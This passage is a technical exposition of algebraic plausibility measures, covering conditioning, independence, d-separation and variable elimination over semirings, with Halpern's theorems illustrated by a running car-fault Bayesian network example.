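Cancellation raises a similar problem for possibility measures, in which an event is as possible as its most possible world. The two usual ways to condition such a measure are *min-based* and *product-based*. Min-based conditioning sets Poss(U | V) to 1 if U ∩ V is as possible as V, and to Poss(U ∩ V) otherwise. Product-based conditioning divides Poss(U ∩ V) by Poss(V). With min-based conditioning, ⊗ is the minimum, which does not allow cancellation in general, since min(0.7, 0.4) and min(0.9, 0.4) are both 0.4. But neither pair can arise, because the definition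 of conditioning makes a pair (a, c) admissible only if a is below c or a is 1. So if min(a, c) is below c, then a is min(a, c), and if min(a, c) equals c, then a is 1. Since a can always be recovered, Alg4 holds.

A cancellation law that held for all pairs of values would rule out min-based possibility if ⊗ also had to be commutative, as an example from Friedman and Halpern shows. Let A lie inside B, with possibilities 1/4 and 1/2. Alg2 gives the value of A both as 1/4 ⊗ 1/2 (A given B, then B) and as 1 ⊗ 1/4 (B given A, then A). If ⊗ were commutative, 1/2 ⊗ 1/4 would equal 1 ⊗ 1/4, and cancelling 1/4 would make 1/2 equal to 1. The restricted law does not allow this cancellation, because 1/2 is neither below 1/4 nor equal to 1, so the pair (1/2, 1/4) never arises.

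The distributive law must cover sums of any length. In an earlier version of the paper, Halpern stated it only for sums of two terms. The general law does not follow from the two-term version, because a may form an admissible pair with a whole sum but not with its partial sums.

### The operations in five frameworks

Halpern shows that the following frameworks are algebraic. In the last column, x is the value of U ∩ V and y is the value of V, which must not be ⊥.

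| Framework | Values, from ⊥ to ⊤ | a ⊕ b | a ⊗ b | Value of U given V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 to 1 | min(1, a + b) | a × b | x / y |
| Ranking functions | ∞ down to 0, in whole numbers | min(a, b) | a + b | x − y |
| Possibility, min-based | 0 to 1 | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | x if x < y, 1 if x = y |
| Possibility, product-based | 0 to 1 | max(a, b) | a × b | x / y |
| Sets of probability measures | lists of probabilities, one for each measure | add entry by entry, up to 1 | multiply entry by entry | divide entry by entry |

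The paper gives the capped sum for probability as max(1, a + b), which must be a misprint for min(1, a + b). With max, the probability that a car has either of two rare faults would be 1. The same proof uses min for sets of measures.

A set of measures is algebraic only if one keeps the whole list of values, one from each measure. With one value from each mechanic, the lists for the two electrical causes, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), add up to (0.4, 0.4), and the lists for the two fuel causes, both (0.3, 0.1), add up to (0.6, 0.2). These are the correct values for the two unions. If a measure gives the condition probability 0, its entry in the list is a star, meaning "undefined", and the operations need special rules for stars. Belief functions are missing from the table because neither of the two well-known ways of conditioning them gives an algebraic measure.

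### Earlier algebras of belief

Darwiche and Ginsberg (1992) had already given uncertainty an algebra in *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*. Their "degrees of support" need not be numbers or have an order. They proved that a sum, a form of division and a product must exist if belief has certain intuitive properties, such as that accepting something already accepted changes nothing. The degrees of support can even be sentences. In one of their systems, a statement's degree of support is the objection to it. The objection to "A or B", for incompatible A and B, is that the objections to both hold. The objection to "A and B" is that there is an objection to A or an objection to B given A. So ⊕ is logical "and", and ⊗ is logical "or". They also proved that in any system with the intuitive properties, verifying a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible, except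 in extreme cases. The mathematician George Pólya had described this as a pattern of plausible reasoning, and Pearl had cited it in favour of probability.

This approach defines the order of the values through the sum, so a is at most b if adding some value to a gives b. Friedman and Halpern object that the approach cannot start from an order that someone already has. If a person says only that world w is more plausible than world w′, no third value can be added to the value of w′ to give that of w, so the two values are incomparable.

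*General Belief Measures* (Weydert 2013, first published in 1994) makes stronger assumptions. Its values are linearly ordered, so any two are comparable, and both operations apply to every pair of values. The postulates include distribution and a guarantee of division, meaning that any value is the product of a given larger value and some third value. Weydert then defines the conditional value of A given B as the unique value that yields the value of A ∩ B when multiplied by the value of B. Weydert prefers a linear order partly for decision theory and suggests modelling incomparable values with sets of measures. The drawback, as Friedman and Halpern point out, is that the framework excludes min-based possibility, as the example with 1/4 and 1/2 above shows.

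Wilson (2013), in *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability*, which also dates from 1994, first assumed no structure on the values. To make independence symmetric, he added a product with a cancellation property: if a ⊗ b = c ⊗ a and a is not 0, then b = c. Min-based possibility violates this condition too, for example when a = 1/4, b = 1/2 and c = 1.

Friedman and Halpern instead asked what conditions a measure must meet for the operations to exist. A sum exists exactly when replacing two disjoint events with two other disjoint events of the same values never changes the value of the union. The mechanics' lower probabilities fail this test. A monotonic sum exists exactly when, in addition, raising the value of either event never lowers the value of the union. Such a sum is commutative but, contrary to Darwiche and Ginsberg's claim, need not be associative, so (a ⊕ b)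 ⊕ c may differ from a ⊕ (b ⊕ c). If three disjoint events have the values a, b and c, both expressions equal the value of their union. But there may be no such trio. One pair of disjoint events may have the values a ⊕ b and c, and an unrelated pair the values a and b ⊕ c. Both expressions are then defined, but the two unions can have different values, and Friedman and Halpern report a measure in which they do. Similarly, ⊗ is guaranteed to be associative only on values from a chain of conditions, such as those in the chain rule.

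They also prove that every unconditional plausibility measure has some conditional extension whose product is commutative and associative and allows cancellation. The laws are still not trivial, because for probabilities, ranks and possibilities this extension generally differs from the usual conditioning and leaves incomparable many conditional values that the usual conditioning compares.

### When tables determine one measure

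So far we have started with a measure and used the operations to describe it, but someone who builds a network starts with a graph and tables and wants to know which measure they define. The table entries do not determine ⊕ and ⊗, since an entry of 0.9 could be a probability or a possibility. Halpern therefore fixes a set of values, a ⊕ and a ⊗, and considers only standard algebraic measures that use these operations and for which every set of worlds is an event. The question is whether exactly one such measure fits the graph and the tables.

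At most one measure can fit the graph and its tables. Alg2 and the independencies in the graph fix the value of each world as a product of table entries, Alg1 then fixes the value of every event, and Alg4 fixes every conditional value. The difficulty is to show that the result is a measure of the required kind and agrees with the tables. Alg1 to Alg4 apply only to an existing measure, so the conditions needed here must concern the values and operations themselves. Halpern calls it "somewhat surprising how many assumptions are required" to reproduce what is simple for probability. There are eight assumptions, and they refer to sets of admissible pairs for ⊗ and admissible lists for ⊕, which one must choose in advance.

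| Purpose | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Order of combination | BN1 | ⊕ and ⊗ are commutative and associative. |
| Identities | BN2 | For every value d, ⊤ ⊗ d = d, ⊥ ⊗ d = ⊥ and ⊥ ⊕ d = d, and these combinations are admissible. |
| Distribution | BN3 | ⊗ distributes over ⊕ from the left and from the right, if all the combinations involved are admissible. |
| Cancellation | BN4 | If a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ c, both pairs are admissible and c is not ⊥, then a ≤ b. |
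| Division | BN5 | If an admissible sum d₁ ⊕ … ⊕ dₖ is at most d, one can "divide" it by d. There is an admissible list d′₁, …, d′ₖ such that d′ᵢ ⊗ d = dᵢ for each i and (d′₁ ⊕ … ⊕ d′ₖ) ⊗ d = d₁ ⊕ … ⊕ dₖ, with all these products admissible. |
| Closure | BN6 | An admissible list stays admissible if one reorders it or cuts terms off its end, and every single value is an admissible list. |
| Closure | BN7 | If two lists are admissible for ⊕, and every term of one forms an admissible pair with every term of the other, then the list of all these products is admissible for ⊕. |
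| Monotonicity | BN8 | Cutting terms off the end of an admissible sum never raises its value. |

Conditioning requires division, which is easy to overlook because ordinary arithmetic provides it. Suppose the car's owner grades surprise on a scale of 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to infinity, with no 1. Ranking functions combine grades by taking minimums and adding, and both operations always give a grade on this scale. Now let an empty tank have grade 2 and a flat battery grade 3, and suppose the owner learns that the car has at least one of these faults. This event has grade 2, so the new grade of a flat battery should give 3 when added to 2. That grade would be 1, which the scale lacks, so no measure on this scale fits the owner's tables.

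Two further conditions concern the tables:

- R1: For each node and each combination of its parents' states, the entries for the node's states form an admissible list, and their ⊕ is ⊤.
- R2: If one lists the nodes with parents before children and picks any world, the products of table entries needed to compute its value are admissible.

R1 replaces the rule that the probabilities in a row add up to 1. R2 always holds for probability, where any two values are admissible for ⊗, but tables for min-based possibility can easily violate it. As printed, R2 multiplies the entries from the first node to the last, whereas Alg2 and the proof of the theorem go from the last node to the first. The order matters for min-based possibility, where (0.2, 0.5) is an admissible pair but (0.5, 0.2) is not.

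Halpern's Theorem 5.6 states that if the values and operations satisfy BN1 to BN8 and the tables satisfy R1 and R2, exactly one measure of the required kind fits the network. According to Halpern, all five frameworks in the table of operations satisfy BN1 to BN8. Some theories of causation include judgements of how normal a situation is. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) draws on this work to store those judgements in the same compact way as probabilities.

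The proof first builds the measure. Each world gets the product of its table entries, taken from the last node back to the first, and each event gets the ⊕ of the values of its worlds. Conditional values come next. Let V be an event whose value is above ⊥. BN6, BN7, R1 and R2 ensure that the values of the worlds in V form an admissible list, and by BN8 none of these values exceeds Pl(V). BN5 then supplies, for each of these worlds, a value that gives the world's own value when multiplied by Pl(V), and BN4 ensures that there is only one. Pl(U | V) is the ⊕ of these new values over the worlds in U ∩ V. It follows from BN5 that

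Pl(U | V) ⊗ Pl(V) = Pl(U ∩ V).

The next task is to check that this is an algebraic measure. Alg1, Alg3 and Alg4 follow almost directly from the corresponding BN conditions. For Alg2, one multiplies the right-hand side by Pl(V′) and uses the equation above twice:

(Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′)) ⊗ Pl(V′)
= Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ (Pl(V | V′) ⊗ Pl(V′))
= Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V ∩ V′)
= Pl(U ∩ V ∩ V′).

The same equation shows that Pl(U ∩ V | V′) ⊗ Pl(V′) also equals Pl(U ∩ V ∩ V′). Cancelling Pl(V′) by BN4 gives Alg2. BN1 must include associativity because the first step regroups the terms.

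The last step is to recover the tables and the independencies from the measure. The entry for dead lights given a flat battery, Pl(L | B), is an example. Pl(B ∩ L) is a ⊕ of four products, one for each combination of tank and engine states, and each product contains the factors Pl(L | B) and Pl(B). Because ⊗ distributes over ⊕, we can first combine the engine's two entries, which give ⊤ by R1, and then the tank's two entries, which also give ⊤. This leaves Pl(L | B) ⊗ Pl(B), and cancelling Pl(B) shows that the measure's value for L given B equals the table entry.

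Independence also requires ⊗ to be commutative. The tank should be independent of the battery and the lights, so the value of F ∩ B ∩ L should be Pl(F) ⊗ Pl(L | B) ⊗ Pl(B). Summing out the engine gives the same factors in a different order, Pl(L | B) ⊗ Pl(F) ⊗ Pl(B), because the tank comes before the lights in the list of nodes. If ⊗ were not commutative, the two values could differ, and the measure built from the tables could make the tank and the lights dependent, which the graph rules out.

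## Reading independence from the graph

The independence assumptions behind the car's graph imply other independencies. For example, the lights give no information about the tank until someone tries the engine. For probability, a test on the paths of the graph finds all the implied independencies. Using the test with other measures requires a suitable definition of independence and a proof that it obeys four rules.

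### Independence in both directions

Halpern remarks that no measure of uncertainty can state directly that two events have nothing to do with each other. A definition can only capture the "footprint" that this leaves on the values. Events U and V are independent given V′ when both of the following hold:

- If V ∩ V′ is a condition, then Pl(U | V ∩ V′) = Pl(U | V′).
- If U ∩ V′ is a condition, then Pl(V | U ∩ V′) = Pl(V | V′).

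Variables X and Y are independent given Z, written I(X, Y | Z), when every value of X is independent of every value of Y given any value of Z. X, Y and Z may also be sets of variables.

For ordinary probability, each half of the definition implies the other, so textbooks can state only one. For other measures, including min-based possibility, one half can hold without the other. The same is true of probability if one may condition on events of probability 0. Suppose the owner has just filled the tank and sets P(F) to 0, but keeps the table for the engine. A failed start leaves the probability of an empty tank at 0, so the first half holds. But if the tank turned out to be empty, the probability of a failed start would rise from 0.0198 to 0.99, so the second half fails. A definition that used only the first half would count the tank and the engine as independent.

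Peter Walley, a statistician who works on imprecise probabilities, calls the one-sided relation *irrelevance* and defines independence as irrelevance in both directions. He also requires that U remain independent of V when "not U" replaces U, which follows for probability but not in general. Halpern omits this requirement because it would only lengthen the proofs. It makes no difference for yes-or-no variables, since the definition of independence for variables already covers both answers.

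### Why multiplication is not enough

Many textbooks define independence by a product, P(U, V) = P(U) × P(V). In 1978 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, applied the same idea to possibility measures and called it *noninteraction*. For any algebraic measure, U and V do not interact given a condition V′ when

Pl(U ∩ V | V′) = Pl(U | V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′).

Independence implies noninteraction, which means that Pl(U ∩ V | V′) = Pl(U | V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′). By Alg2, the left side equals Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′), and independence lets us replace the first factor with Pl(U | V′). If we cannot condition on V ∩ V′, both sides are ⊥.

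To go back from noninteraction to independence, one compares the two products,

Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′) = Pl(U | V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′),

and tries to cancel the factor they share. Alg4 may not allow this. It covers only admissible pairs, and nothing guarantees that the pair on the right is admissible. Halpern therefore assumes a stronger law, under which any factor above ⊥ cancels whatever the other values are, and also assumes that the measure is standard, which ensures that Pl(V | V′) is above ⊥. Under these two assumptions, noninteraction and independence coincide. They coincide for ordinary conditional probability, ranking functions and product-based possibility, but not for min-based possibility or sets of probability measures.

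An example with two worlds, a and b, shows why the measure must be standard. World a has probability 1 and world b has probability 0, but b may still serve as a condition, with P(b | b) = 1. The event {b} does not interact with itself, because 0 = 0 × 0. Yet it is not independent of itself, since learning b raises its probability from 0 to 1. Strong cancellation holds here, so the failure comes entirely from conditioning on an event of probability 0. The same failure occurs in any algebraic measure that allows some event of value ⊥ as a condition, because ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ = ⊥. Noninteraction also does not always obey the rules that let us read independence from a graph.

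### Four rules for deriving independence

These rules, called the *semi-graphoid properties*, let us derive new independence statements from old ones. X, Y, Y′ and Z are disjoint sets of variables.

- Symmetry: if I(X, Y | Z), then I(Y, X | Z).
- Decomposition: if I(X, Y ∪ Y′ | Z), then I(X, Y | Z).
- Weak union: if I(X, Y ∪ Y′ | Z), then I(X, Y | Y′ ∪ Z).
- Contraction: if I(X, Y | Z) and I(X, Y′ | Y ∪ Z), then I(X, Y ∪ Y′ | Z).

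In the car, the tank is independent of the battery and the lights taken together. By decomposition, it is independent of the lights alone. By weak union, it is also independent of the lights given the battery's state. Conversely, by contraction, if the tank is independent of the battery, and independent of the lights given the battery's state, then it is independent of the two together.

Halpern proves the four rules from the laws for algebraic measures. Symmetry follows from the definition alone, which already covers both directions. Contraction needs little more than Alg2, and the other two rules depend on distribution and cancellation. In the proofs below, x, y, y′ and z are particular values of X, Y, Y′ and Z, and a comma means "and". Both proofs assume that I(X, Y ∪ Y′ | Z) holds and that the events after the bar are conditions.

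For decomposition, first suppose that someone learns x. By Alg1, the value of y is the sum of the values of "y and y′" over all y′, and by assumption none of these values changes:

Pl(y | x, z) = ⊕ Pl(y, y′ | x, z) = ⊕ Pl(y, y′ | z) = Pl(y | z).

The other half, where someone learns y, uses reasoning by cases:

Pl(x | y, z)
= ⊕ Pl(x | y, y′, z) ⊗ Pl(y′ | y, z)
= ⊕ Pl(x | z) ⊗ Pl(y′ | y, z)
= Pl(x | z) ⊗ (⊕ Pl(y′ | y, z))
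= Pl(x | z) ⊗ ⊤ = Pl(x | z).

The second line is the law of total probability, and the third applies the assumption. The fourth uses Alg3 to move the common factor outside the sum, and the sum is then ⊤ because the cases cover everything. For the tank and the lights, with the battery supplying the cases, this is the calculation

P(F | L) = 0.1 × 0.476 + 0.1 × 0.524 = 0.1 × (0.476 + 0.524) = 0.1.

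Restricting Alg3 to admissible values causes no problem, because the assumption makes Pl(x | z) equal to Pl(x | y, y′, z), which Alg2 multiplies by Pl(y′ | y, z).

For weak union, someone who knows y′ and z learns x, and the value of y must not change. The assumption says that Pl(y, y′ | x, z) = Pl(y, y′ | z). Applying Alg2 to each side gives

Pl(y | x, y′, z) ⊗ Pl(y′ | x, z) = Pl(y | y′, z) ⊗ Pl(y′ | z).

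The two right-hand factors are equal by the first half of the decomposition proof, with y and y′ exchanged. We can therefore cancel them by Alg4, which leaves Pl(y | x, y′, z) = Pl(y | y′, z). The other half, where someone learns y, holds because Pl(x | y, y′, z) and Pl(x | y′, z) both equal Pl(x | z), the first by the assumption and the second by decomposition.

The cancellation works only if c is above ⊥. This holds in a standard measure, because otherwise Alg2 would give "x, y′ and z" the value ⊥, and that event could not be a condition. Halpern states the theorem for every algebraic measure and cites Acc4 at this step, but Acc4 guarantees only that every event with a value above ⊥ is a condition, not that every condition has a value above ⊥.

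Weak union can fail for a measure that is not standard. Suppose a car's owner has just filled the tank and fitted a new battery, and so gives probability 0 to an empty tank and to a flat battery. The owner also thinks the car is equally likely to have spent the night in the street or in the garage. Either fault alone would leave these odds even, but both together would convince the owner that thieves were responsible, and thieves work only in the street. The owner finds thieves so improbable that after discovering one fault, wherever the car had been, the owner would still give the other probability 0. The tank is then independent of the battery and the parking place together. But if the owner already knows that the battery is flat, learning that the tank is also empty raises the probability that the car was in the street from 1/2 to 1.

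### The same rules from weaker assumptions

Wilson starts from one-sided independence and assumes no structure on the values. Contraction then holds without further assumptions, and decomposition holds exactly when weak union does. Decomposition and weak union both follow from a requirement he calls *conditional coherence*. If x has the same value given every possible y, x must already have that value before anyone learns y. Algebraic measures meet this requirement because of distributivity, as the calculation with 0.1 illustrates. Wilson notes that there is good reason for belief functions and lower probabilities to violate it.

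Symmetry, which Wilson considers the most natural of the four rules, is the hardest to obtain in this approach. He introduces a product with a cancellation property to obtain it. He also offers an alternative, which counts two sets of variables as independent only when one-sided independence holds in both directions. This relation obeys all four rules if the values are conditionally coherent, some technical provisos hold, and the joint table for Y and Y′ determines both the table for Y and the table for Y′ given Y, and is determined by those two together. The last condition requires less than Halpern's laws, because each table may depend on the others as a whole, whereas ⊕ and ⊗ have to work entry by entry.

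### The d-separation test

A *trail* is a route through the graph that follows arrows in either direction. A node in the middle of a trail is a *collider* if the arrows on both sides point into it, as S is on the trail F → S ← B. A set Z of observed variables blocks a trail in either of two cases:

- Some node in the middle of the trail is in Z and is not a collider.
- Some collider on the trail is not in Z, and neither are any of its descendants.

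Z *d-separates* X from Y if it blocks every trail between them. In the car example, any two variables not joined by an arrow have only one trail between them.

| Pair | Trail | Separated when one observes | Connected when one observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, battery | F → S ← B | nothing, or L | S, or both S and L |
| Tank, lights | F → S ← B → L | nothing, B, or both B and S | S |
| Engine, lights | S ← B → L | B, or both B and F | nothing, or F |

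The first row describes explaining away, and the second shows why testing the battery makes the lights useless as evidence about the tank, even after a failed start.

No collider in the car network has a descendant, so we add one. Suppose that the owner takes the bus with probability 0.5 if the engine fails to start and 0.05 if it starts. A neighbour who sees the owner at the bus stop gives an empty tank a probability of 0.483. If the neighbour then learns that the battery is flat, the probability drops to 0.1. Seeing the owner at the bus stop is only indirect evidence of a failed start, but it is enough to make the tank and the battery dependent.

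### From the graph to the measures and back

A graph is *compatible* with a measure if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For the car, this gives a short list of statements, including that the tank is independent of the battery and the lights, and that the lights are independent of the tank and the engine given the battery. Thomas Verma proved in 1986, and Dan Geiger, Verma and Judea Pearl in 1990, that whenever Z d-separates X from Y, one can derive I(X, Y | Z) from such a list with the four rules alone. For example, the battery and the engine together separate the tank from the lights in the table above. The corresponding independence follows from the statement about the lights by weak union, which moves the engine among the known variables, and then symmetry.

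The derivation uses only the four rules, so its conclusion holds for every measure that obeys them and is compatible with the graph. The test therefore works for degrees of surprise, possibilities and any other standard algebraic measure. It can fail for other measures, as the example of the thieves shows. That owner's beliefs are compatible with a graph that has an arrow from the parking place to the battery and no trail from the tank to either. Yet given a flat battery, the tank and the parking place are dependent.

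The four rules can also be used to build a graph for a given measure. One orders the variables and gives each variable, as its parents, a smallest set of earlier variables such that, given that set, it is independent of all the earlier ones. Verma proved that the resulting graph is compatible with the measure when the measure is a probability, and Halpern observes that the proof uses only the four rules. This construction, applied in the order L, S, B, F, produced the larger network for the same car.

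A variable can have more than one possible set of parents. Suppose a voltmeter reads low exactly when the battery is flat. The lights are independent of the battery given the voltmeter, and independent of the voltmeter given the battery, so either could be the lights' only parent. A fifth rule, *intersection*, excludes such cases. If I(X, Y | Y′ ∪ Z) and I(X, Y′ | Y ∪ Z), then I(X, Y ∪ Y′ | Z). This example violates the rule because the lights depend on the battery and voltmeter together.

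According to Wilson, the literature generally assumed that intersection holds only for probabilities that are never 0. Wilson gives a weaker requirement. For each value of Z, the values of Y and Y′ form the rows and columns of a chessboard that keeps only the possible squares. Intersection holds if, on every such board, a rook can travel between any two of these squares without landing on a missing one. The flat-battery board has just two squares, at opposite corners, so a rook can't get from one to the other.

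Wilson's own example uses a visitor's shoe size and two measurements of the visitor's height, one rounded down to the millimetre and one rounded to the nearest millimetre. The squares for the possible pairs of measurements form a staircase that the rook can climb. Given either measurement, the other adds almost nothing about shoe size. If we treated "almost nothing" as nothing and declared both independencies, intersection would imply that shoe size is independent of height.

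The test finds only independences that always hold, but it might miss some of them. Halpern's Theorem 5.10 shows that it misses none if the set of values is *rich*, meaning that it contains two values d and d′, both above ⊥, whose sum is ⊤ and whose products with each other are admissible up to the length that the network requires. Halpern's definition omits "both above ⊥", but the theorem fails without this condition, because ⊤ and ⊥ would then always qualify. If the only probabilities are 0 and 1, for example, a measure puts all its probability on a single world, so all variables are independent whatever the graph.

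If Z does not separate X from Y, the proof constructs a measure in which X and Y are dependent given Z. It keeps only the arrows on an open trail between X and Y and on a path from each of the trail's colliders down to Z. Every node then has at most two parents. A node without parents gets the values d and d′ for its two states. A node with one parent copies it, and a node with two parents is "yes" when exactly one of them is. In the car example, with S observed, the engine fails if and only if there is exactly one fault. After a failed start a flat battery is still possible, but learning that the tank is empty rules it out. For probability, d and d′ can both be 1/2. For ranking functions and possibility measures, both can be ⊤, because there ⊤ ⊕ ⊤ = ⊤.

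The theorem concerns independencies that hold in *every* compatible measure, but a particular measure can have more. If the engine's table had the same entries for an empty tank as for a full one, the engine and the tank would be independent despite the arrow between them.

### Separation as disconnection

Fritz and Klingler (2023), in *The d-Separation Criterion in Categorical Probability*, replace the graph with a *string diagram*, in which each table is a box and each variable is a wire that can branch. To test whether Z separates X from Y, they discard every other variable, remove any box left with no outputs, and cut the wires for Z. Z separates X from Y if the two are then disconnected.

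In the car example, one discards the engine and the lights to test whether the tank and the battery are independent when nothing is observed. This leaves the boxes for the tank and the battery unconnected. If the engine is observed, its box stays, and the tank and the battery remain connected through its inputs even after one cuts its output wire. The test therefore handles colliders without a separate rule. Fritz and Klingler prove that it agrees with d-separation whenever the diagram comes from an ordinary graph. It also covers diagrams that ordinary graphs do not represent directly, such as those with a box that produces two variables.

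Their main theorem applies to any *Markov category*, an abstract setting in which one can compose boxes, copy variables and discard them, provided that *conditionals* exist. This proviso means that one can always generate several outputs one after another, each from the inputs and the outputs already generated, as the product rule does for probability. For a diagram in which every variable is an output and no box occurs twice, the theorem says that three properties of a joint distribution are equivalent:

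- It factorises as the diagram prescribes.
- It has every independence that the test finds.
- The outputs of each box are independent of their non-descendants, given the box's inputs.

Conditionals exist for finite probability tables, Gaussian variables and the usual kinds of continuous variables, but not always for probability on arbitrary spaces. The theorem assumes they exist only when deriving the independencies from the factorisation. In the reverse direction, the independence statements themselves imply that certain conditionals exist. The theorem also holds when each outcome is marked only as possible (1) or impossible (0), with 1 + 1 = 1.

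A setting of this kind already has much of the structure that Halpern has to assume. In the finite examples, composing two boxes means adding up products of their entries, so the setting already includes a sum and a product that distributes over it. Conditionals take the place of division. Fritz and Klingler also define independence differently, as a factorisation, which is closer to noninteraction. The factors need not be unique, and a conditional can be anything where its condition has probability 0. When they call d-separation *complete*, they mean that the independencies guarantee the factorisation, whereas Theorem 5.10 guarantees that d-separation detects every independence that holds in all compatible measures.

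### Independence without degrees of belief

*An Algebraic Notion of Conditional Independence, and Its Application to Knowledge Representation* (Heyninck, 2024) extends conditional independence beyond measures of uncertainty to operators, which take a set of conclusions and return what follows from it in one step. Two parts of a problem are independent given a third if the operator splits into two smaller ones, each of which needs only its own part and the third.

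One of Heyninck's examples is a logic program in which person a infects b and c if they had contact and are not vaccinated. Once a's infection is settled, conclusions about b and conclusions about c no longer affect each other. A solver can then find stable sets of conclusions by running two smaller searches in parallel and combining the results. This definition of independence uses no sums or products of values. It divides up a computation but does not by itself show how to combine uncertain evidence.

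Other work has a computer check the proofs. Reynald Affeldt, Jacques Garrigue and Takafumi Saikawa verified the four rules and intersection for finite probability in the proof assistant Coq. Sargsyan (2026) later used another proof assistant, Cubical Agda, to verify that d-separation is sound on every finite graph without loops, but this general result is for interventions, where someone sets variables instead of observing them. For ordinary conditioning, the verified proof covers only three basic patterns: a chain, a fork and a collider. The paper's version of weak union is also weaker than the usual one, because it sums out the extra variable instead of conditioning on it, and its proof is essentially that of decomposition.

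Sargsyan also found that a standard law for mixing distributions is too weak for conditioning. The law allows mixing in either order, for example over the battery first or the tank first, provided that the inner mixtures use the same weight. They do before the owner turns the key, because the probability of an empty tank is 0.1 whether the battery is flat or sound. After a failed start, the probability is still 0.1 if the battery is flat but rises to 0.917 if the battery is sound. Bayes' rule relates the two weights, and Sargsyan proves a more general law that allows them to differ.

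## How inference uses the distributive law

Independence lets us write a joint distribution as a product of small tables, but the car's owner wants single numbers, such as the probability of a flat battery. A program can compute these by *variable elimination*, which uses the distributive law to remove, one at a time, the variables that the question does not concern.

### Removing one variable at a time

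Suppose again that the engine has failed and the lights are dead, and the owner asks about the battery. The program first discards every table entry that contradicts the observations. This leaves four numbers in the engine's table, one for each combination of faults, and two in the table for the lights. Only the battery and the tank are still unknown, so the program only has to sum over the tank.

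Two tables mention the tank: its own and the engine's. The program multiplies them and adds up the results over the two states of the tank. This gives a new table with one entry for each state of the battery:

flat battery: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99
sound battery: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108

The remaining tables involve only the battery. Multiplying by them gives 0.00891 for a flat battery and 0.00107 for a sound one. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the 0.893 found earlier.

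Peyrard and colleagues describe the general step for removing a variable. The program multiplies all the tables that include it into one, adds up the entries that differ only in that variable's state, and puts the result back among the other tables. Commutativity and associativity let the program group the relevant tables, and the distributive law lets it leave the others out of the sum. If nobody had tried the lights, removing them would give 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for a flat battery and 0.01 + 0.99 = 1 for a sound one. Multiplying by a table of ones changes nothing, so the program could have ignored the lights from the start.

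The reduction in arithmetic grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose we have a chain of n yes-or-no variables, X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₙ, and want the probabilities of the two states of Xₙ. Without moving any factors, we multiply n table entries for each of the 2ⁿ worlds and then add the results, which takes (n − 1) × 2ⁿ multiplications and 2ⁿ − 2 additions. With elimination, we remove X₁, then X₂, and so on. Each removal produces a table with two entries, and each entry takes two multiplications and one addition, for a total of 4(n − 1) multiplications and 2(n − 1) additions.

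| Variables in the chain | Multiplications, full list | Multiplications, elimination | Additions, full list | Additions, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 16 | 30 | 8 |
| 10 | 9,216 | 36 | 1,022 | 18 |
| 20 | 19,922,944 | 76 | 1,048,574 | 38 |

A program could list the worlds more cleverly by reusing partial products, but it would still need about 2ⁿ⁺¹ multiplications.

### Other pairs of operations

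Nothing in the general step depends on what the numbers mean. It works in any *commutative semiring*, which Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024), in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, define as a set of values with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, that obey these laws:

- Both operations are commutative and associative.
- There is a value 0 with 0 ⊕ a = a and 0 ⊗ a = 0, and a value 1 with 1 ⊗ a = a.
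- a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c).

Halpern's conditions BN1 to BN3 are much the same as the semiring laws, except that some of them apply only to admissible combinations, while a semiring must obey its laws everywhere. Probabilities with a capped sum therefore do not form a semiring, but the non-negative numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication do. But a semiring does not need an order, cancellation or division.

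Here is the same calculation for the car with four different pairs of operations. For (min, +), each table entry is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so less likely states have larger entries. For (max, min), the entries are made-up possibilities. A flat battery has possibility 0.2, an empty tank 0.5, and a sound battery and a full tank 1 each. A failed start has possibility 1 if there is any fault and 0.1 otherwise. Dead lights have possibility 1 with a flat battery and 0.1 with a sound one.

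| ⊕, ⊗ | After removing the tank (flat, sound) | Result (flat, sound) | Question answered for each state of the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, × | 0.99, 0.108 | 0.00891, 0.00107 | How probable is this state together with the evidence? |
| max, × | 0.891, 0.099 | 0.00802, 0.00098 | How probable is the most probable world with this state and the evidence? |
| min, + | 0.115, 2.313 | 4.826, 6.928 | What is the lowest total cost of such a world? |
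| max, min | 1, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1 | How possible is the most possible such world, if a world is only as possible as its least possible table entry? |

The second and third rows describe the same worlds, because the negative logarithm turns products into sums and reverses the order. Since max and min always pick one of their inputs, the program can recover the most probable world by recording which state of the tank was picked at each removal. For a flat battery, the full tank was picked, so the most probable explanation of the evidence is a flat battery and nothing else.

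Speech recognisers and other programs use this method on *hidden Markov chains*, in which each hidden state depends on the previous one and produces an observation. With K possible states at each of T steps, there are K^T sequences of states, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable one in roughly T × K² operations. Peyrard and colleagues show that this algorithm is variable elimination with max and ×, starting from the last state.

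In *Semiring Programming*, Belle and De Raedt (2016) build a programming language on this idea, in which the user writes a logical formula, a weight for each basic statement and a semiring. In one example, the formula is "p or q", and the weights are 1 for p, 2 for "not p", 3 for q and 4 for "not q". Three worlds satisfy the formula, with weights 3, 4 and 6. With (max, ×) the program returns 6, the highest weight, and with (+, ×) it returns 13, the total weight. If every world has weight 1, addition gives the number of solutions, three, while logical "or" shows only that at least one exists.

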